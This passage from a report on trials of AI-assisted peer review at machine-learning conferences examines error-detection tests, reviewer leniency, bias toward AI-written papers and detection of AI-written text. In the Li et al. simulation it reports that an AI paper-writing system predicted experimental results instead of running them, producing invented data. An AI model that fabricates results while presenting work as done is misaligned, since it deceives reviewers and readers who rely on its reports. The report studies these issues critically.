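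SPECS measures how many inserted errors a review catches but not how many false alarms it raises, so a system that objected to almost everything would score very well. Respondents complained about this tendency in the AI reviews, and a five-stage system has more opportunities to raise objections than a single prompt. Some of the 21-point improvement could therefore come from making more objections rather than better ones. The team did not give the test to human reviewers, so it is unknown whether 63.9% is better or worse than a typical reviewer's score.

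The appendix reports two checks on the test itself. In the first, two people independently examined 35 of the inserted errors. They agreed that 22 were valid errors that a reviewer should point out and that nine were too minor, and they disagreed about four. They accepted only three of seven errors in presentation and three of seven in significance. If the sample is representative, a good reviewer might reasonably leave out more than a third of the "errors" in SPECS. In the second check, two other people confirmed 39 of 40 verdicts by the judge model, so the judging was reliable.

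### Promised results that did not appear

Biswas and colleagues report no results for the other planned use of AI, summarizing reviewers' discussions. AAAI had also said it would estimate the pilot's environmental impact. The paper gives the financial cost but no such estimate.

### What followed

Members of the AAAI team later worked on a more cautious experiment at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. Under EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* for 2026, authors could opt in to receive AI reviews and give feedback on them, and these reviews would not inform any decision. The organizers would use either models on their own computers or outside models with the same no-retention guarantee as at AAAI. Jessy Li, one of the AAAI researchers, was a program chair. According to the study notice, the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer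 Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), the researchers want to compare reviews on usefulness and factual accuracy. The accuracy comparison is the more valuable of the two, since the AAAI survey recorded only impressions of accuracy.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors AI feedback earlier, before they submit. It divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, searches the web to remove invented papers and theorems, and then combines the results. Google offered it to authors at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, in November 2025 and at ICML in January 2026, and it reviewed more than 4,700 papers. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of survey respondents at STOC and 92.1% at ICML would use it again. One STOC author, Vijay Vazirani, said that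 it had found "a subtle though fatal bug" in an algorithm, in time to fix it.

At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors whose papers contained theory said that the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results had run new experiments because of it. These figures come from *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues. Some of its other results differ from those in the Google paper. The retrospective reports that 73.3% of 869 respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while the Google paper reports 90.7% of 733. Leaving out some of the 869 responses cannot explain the difference, because the Google paper's smaller group contains more satisfied authors (about 665) than the retrospective's (about 637).

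The tool also makes mistakes. Only 55.8% of STOC respondents and 64.8% of ICML respondents described its feedback as mostly or entirely factual, and one of the most common complaints was that it marked correct proofs as wrong. Such mistakes do less damage before submission than in a review, because authors can usually recognize them and nobody who decides on the paper sees them. NeurIPS offered an updated version on the same terms in 2026, as Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*.

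Google's researchers also tested a version of the tool on real errors by human authors. They selected 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 errors in equations or proofs that had led to corrections or retractions. The tool caught 26 of the errors, while a single request to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 16. The test avoids the main weakness of SPECS, which used artificial errors, and suggests that elaborate systems also have an advantage on real ones. But the sample is small, and the test, like SPECS, gives no false-alarm rate. In addition, the version that authors used at STOC and ICML ran on an older model.

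For its 2027 conference, AAAI planned to revise the system based on the first pilot and again add one AI review, without ratings, to each paper's human reviews in Phase 1. It said that the AI reviews would have no formal role, but that area chairs and reviewers would see them during the discussion. It also planned to provide AI summaries of the discussions again, although it had published no evidence on how well the first ones worked. AAAI did not mention a group of papers without an AI review, so a second year of the pilot may still not show whether these reviews change decisions.

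## Would AI reviewing weaken the scrutiny of AI-written papers?

AI tools probably wrote much of the text in some of the papers that AAAI's system reviewed. Critics fear that this combination lets weak research through. Their argument has three premises:

1. Conferences receive many AI-written papers, which read well even when the research is poor.
2. AI reviewers overlook the weaknesses of these papers or favor their style.
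3. Human reviewers and area chairs lean on what the AI tells them.

If all three are true, conferences will accept more weak AI-written papers than they would with human reviewers alone.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI reviewers can't yet be trusted to judge research impartially, especially when it is AI-generated. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) warns that if AI reviewers do favor AI-written papers, authors could exploit that bias. It adds that ICML's two policies might strengthen the bias by matching authors who accept AI use with reviewers who use AI. In the ICML survey by Kim and colleagues, one respondent feared a future "where LLMs are used to write papers that pass LLM reviews".

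Neither trial measured how AI-written papers fared. ICLR found no significant change in acceptance across all papers, but an effect on a small group of them might not show up in that result. AAAI had no control group. The evidence on this objection therefore comes from other studies.

### How common AI-written papers are

Pangram's detector found that 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions contained more than 50% AI text, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The share appears to be rising fast. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that the same detector flagged at least half of the text in 5.6% of papers sampled from another NeurIPS track in 2025, and in 43.7% in 2026.

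These figures describe the text and do not show who did the research. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the mandatory AI-use statements in 160 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions. In 24 (15%), the authors reported that AI had done research work, such as running experiments, largely on its own. No authors in the sample reported using no AI. Authors have reasons to understate their AI use, so the true share may be higher than 15%.

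There is less support for the idea that good writing hides poor research. Sharma and colleagues found that human reviewers at ICLR 2024 and 2025 gave papers with substantial AI text an average score of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for other papers. The reviewers evidently noticed that many of these papers were weak. But the study counted any paper with an estimated AI share above 15% as having substantial AI text, and most of that text came from models that are now old. Newer models may hide weaknesses better or produce fewer of them.

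### Whether AI reviewers prefer AI-written papers

Li and colleagues simulated a conference to test this. They took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. A DeepSeek model then played the reviewers and the area chair. The AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of the pairs and the human-written one in 26%. The simulated conference accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

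To save time, the system that wrote the papers had predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, so the data were invented. The AI reviewers still accepted most of the papers. Human reviewers who see only a PDF would often miss invented data too, but a high score from an AI reviewer doesn't guarantee even that the experiments were run.

Li and colleagues showed human judges the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers' scores most favored the AI-written paper. The judges chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%. With so few pairs, this preference could be due to chance, and pairs with such large score gaps are not typical.

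The preference might also reflect DeepSeek models scoring their own writing higher, although it persisted when models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reviewed the papers. In a more direct test of style, the team had a model reword 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing the content, and the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that increase may be deserved if the rewording made the prose clearer.

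Revising the papers in response to the AI reviews raised their scores further, and after two rounds the simulated conference had accepted every AI-written paper. But when people checked 22 revised papers, they found improvement on only 81 of the 174 criticisms that editing could have addressed. Another 56 criticisms needed more than editing.

Many systems that write papers now also review and revise them before anyone else sees them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes one such reviewer that combines five AI reviews into one verdict. The team checked it against human decisions on ICLR submissions, which does not establish that it judges AI-generated research well. Revising a paper until an AI reviewer accepts it removes the faults that the AI can find, so a conference that uses a similar model will mostly face the faults that such models miss. More generally, authors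 can write a paper to sway an AI reviewer.

Evidence from real reviews is more reassuring. Sharma and colleagues analyzed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, using word frequencies to identify AI-assisted text. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, review several hundred papers by itself. The table shows, for ICLR, how many more points a paper received from AI-assisted or AI-generated reviews than from human ones.

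| Reviews compared with human reviews | Papers with little AI text | AI-assisted papers | Extra for AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted, all papers | +0.25 | +0.63 | 0.38 |
| AI-assisted, comparing reviews of the same paper | +0.24 | +0.34 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o alone, all papers | +1.62 | +2.25 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o alone, accepted papers | +0.71 | +0.67 | −0.04 |

AI-assisted reviewers do not favor AI-assisted papers by a statistically significant amount when reviews of the same paper are compared. That comparison removes most of the extra score they seem to give AI-assisted papers, leaving a difference of 0.10. Sharma and colleagues attribute the part that disappears to paper quality. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, so the weakest papers gained the most, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

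Even without favoritism, the objection still holds in a modified form, because an AI reviewer that is too kind to every weak paper will also let through weak AI-written ones. The remedy would be a reviewer that is stricter with all papers, whoever wrote them. The finding is also less certain for borderline papers, where a point matters most. One of the team's analyses found a significant advantage of about half a point for AI-assisted papers in the middle of the quality range, while the same-paper comparison found none. That comparison included only about 65 AI-assisted papers at each of the two middle levels, too few to settle the question.

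AI reviewers mark a paper down when its authors say that AI did the work. Leysen and colleagues took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, changed only the AI-use statement, and had six AI reviewers rate the versions on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points. Three also gave lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review. Saying that AI had helped with writing or code made no significant difference.

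This is hardly better scrutiny, since the reviewers checked no code or data and the papers were otherwise identical. It also rewards authors who hide what the AI did. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring the statement but consider withholding it from AI reviewers.

### Leniency toward weak papers

An early study of ICLR 2024 found AI assistance in at least 15.8% of reviews. These reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%, according to a summary in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025).

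Reviews that a model writes alone can be far more generous. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review the same versions of 50 ICLR 2026 submissions that the human reviewers had seen.

| Reviewer | Average score | Average gap between accepted and rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 |
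| Qwen3 | 7.9 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 | 7.9 | −0.03 |

The comparison of gaps slightly favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted. Still, the scores from Qwen3 and Llama 4 contained almost no information about quality. GPT-5, the model behind AAAI's reviews, did considerably better. Its scores were too high, but they correlated moderately with the human scores (0.62). Its reviews also included 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms that the study classed as essential.

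Newer models vary widely in how lenient they are. In the experiment by Leysen and colleagues, two Google models rated 96% and 99% of papers as at least a weak accept, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for only 7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 17%. ICLR had accepted 27.4% of submissions the year before. A conference that used AI scores could get a very harsh or very generous reviewer depending on the model it chose, and would have to calibrate the model first.

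AAAI avoided much of this problem by leaving scores out of its AI reviews, so the studies of scores apply to its trial only in part. A review can still be too favorable if it omits a paper's weaknesses, but Biswas and colleagues heard more complaints about nitpicking.

### Whether people follow the AI

ICLR and AAAI both left every decision to people, which protects against a bad AI review only if those people judge for themselves. At AAAI, 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation, though few respondents had made decisions with it.

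Ordinary reviewers who use AI do not simply copy its verdict. In the data from Sharma and colleagues, AI-assisted reviews were more generous than human ones by about a quarter of a point, while reviews by GPT-4o alone were more generous by over a point and a half. The reviewers using AI seem to have corrected most of its leniency, or used it only to write up their own opinions.

ICML's randomized experiment allows a rough check of whether AI use raises review scores. Pangram classed 64.6% of sampled reviews under the permissive policy as at least partly AI-written, compared with 51.8% under the ban, so the policy did change behavior. Kim and colleagues found that average scores for the same papers differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale between the two policies, with a margin of error of 0.07. If AI use had raised scores in the additional AI-assisted reviews by much more than half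 a point, this comparison would probably have shown it, but it would not have shown an effect as small as the one at ICLR 2024.

Area chairs may matter more, because they recommend the decision. About 49% of their summaries at ICLR 2025 showed substantial AI text. Sharma and colleagues found that papers with such summaries were more likely to be accepted than papers with the same average score and a similar level of disagreement among reviewers. A paper with an otherwise even chance of acceptance would have had about a 55% chance. This could be a direct effect of AI, or area chairs who use AI may be more generous anyway. When given the reviews of 230 papers, GPT-4o recommended accepting 19.1% of them, while the area chairs had accepted 46.5%, so the area chairs were not just passing on the model's recommendations.

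Some reviewers report being swayed. One told Kim and colleagues that they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Most reviewers said they had checked the AI's output very or extremely carefully, but people are not reliable judges of how careful they have been.

NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that should provide better evidence. It randomly assigns reviewers to work alone or with an AI chat. Reviewers take part only if they consent, and receive only papers whose authors have also consented. The system records everything the reviewer and the model write.

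The records should let the researchers trace which criticisms came from the model. The area chairs' blind assessments of the reviews will be harder to interpret if AI makes reviews longer, since longer reviews received higher quality ratings at ICML too. The published plan does not mention comparing AI-written papers with others. NeurIPS had released no results by early December 2026.

### Agents4Science

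The closest thing to a direct test is Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025 that required AI to be the main author of every paper. James Zou, who had announced ICLR's trial, was one of the organizers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three AI reviewers assessed each complete submission, and a human expert then assessed the 79 with the highest scores. The AI reviewers were based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and were given sample ICLR reviews as a guide, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes a system whose developers submitted its paper to the conference.

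The conference accepted 48 papers. If all of them came from the 79 that experts saw, the last stage removed 31 papers that the AI reviewers had rated highly. Some of those may have been cut only because space was limited. Since no person assessed the other 174, nobody knows whether the AI reviewers had rejected better work.

*The Denario project* (2025) reports that only five of the accepted papers were fully AI-generated. The project's AI system wrote one of them, which received the maximum score, but the system's developers thought the paper would need a few improvements and a more reliable analysis before a journal could consider it. This is one anecdote, but it is consistent with the leniency that other studies found.

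Agents4Science had no human-written papers for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI reviewers favor AI authors. It does offer a workable process in which AI reviewers rank the submissions and people check the top ones. People would then catch weak papers that the AI overrates, but they would never see good papers that it underrates.

### What human reviewers miss

The objection depends on human reviewers doing better, which they don't always do. Li and colleagues note that an ICLR workshop and ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, have accepted work by AI research systems. The workshop paper came from the AI Scientist, a system that carries out research and writes it up. If accepting such papers is a sign of weak scrutiny, then human scrutiny can be weak too. But some of the papers may have been good enough, and we can't infer from a few acceptances how many weak papers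 human reviewers would accept.

Human reviewers are also inconsistent and can miss errors. Leysen and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an error deliberately inserted into a paper, while GPT-4 could find certain such errors.

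AAAI's SPECS test suggests that AI reviews can find errors people miss, which would strengthen the scrutiny of every paper, including AI-written ones. This is a good reason to add AI reviews to human ones, but a weaker reason to replace human reviewers, because their mistakes differ from person to person. A conference that uses one model for every paper makes the same mistakes every time, and authors can learn what those mistakes are.

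### Screening papers for AI authorship

A conference can also try to keep AI-written papers out. The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track, for papers that argue for a view about the field, allowed AI in the research but required people to write most of the text. Its chairs argued that AI-generated text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, and that submitting it shifts the work of checking onto reviewers.

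Pangram gave 28.2% of the 969 submissions a score of 100%, meaning that it flagged every passage. Since it judged passages of 250 to 350 words, a few AI sentences might have been enough to flag a whole passage. The chairs therefore repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words and set their thresholds by the results:

- They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without the usual right of appeal. Most scored at least 90%, or at least 80% with other grounds for suspicion. In 22 cases the score was at least 50% and the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.
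- They asked the authors of another 123 papers (12.7%), with scores between 80% and 90%, to prove that they had followed the policy. Authors had to supply a version history showing that the ideas existed before the AI edited the text.

The chairs tested the detector on ten older human-written passages. It flagged none of the versions that a model had edited in permitted ways, such as correcting grammar, polishing sentences or translating. Ten passages are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent. In another test, the stricter method also missed three of ten papers written by ChatGPT, which scored below the 90% threshold.

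Screening for AI text makes sense for position papers, where the argument is most of the contribution. It is less suited to experimental research, because it does not check whether the results are sound, and invented results would pass if an author wrote them up without AI. It would also reject careful studies that AI wrote up. Because so many submissions now contain AI text, a similar rule in a conference's main track would exclude a lot of legitimate work.

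### Objections of principle

Many respondents to the AAAI survey had objections to AI reviews that better accuracy would not resolve. They said that AI undermines the trust and human effort that peer review depends on. Others feared that relying on it would gradually erode people's skill at reviewing.

At ICML, Kim and colleagues asked reviewers who had not used AI why they hadn't. Among those who answered, 11.8% said that peers should do the reviewing regardless of what AI can do, as did 22.0% of the area chairs who answered the same question. Some cited fairness, saying they wanted people to read their own papers and owed other authors the same.

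Replacing a human reviewer with AI would break that bargain, but adding an AI review does not, because authors still get their human reviews. The concern about trust is partly about secrecy, which labels address, and partly about consent, which letting authors choose would help with. When Kim and colleagues asked whether ICML should try labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, 31.7% of respondents favored an optional service, 22.2% wanted AI reviews for all papers and 29.9% wanted none.

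It is harder to say whether AI assistance would weaken reviewers' skills. Research in other kinds of work suggests that it sometimes reduces people's practice in critical thinking and sometimes helps them learn. It probably matters whether reviewers write their own reviews before seeing the AI's output. Reviewers at ICLR 2025 and AAAI-26 did, so they still got the practice. Both trials covered a single round of reviewing, which is too short to show whether anyone's skill declined.
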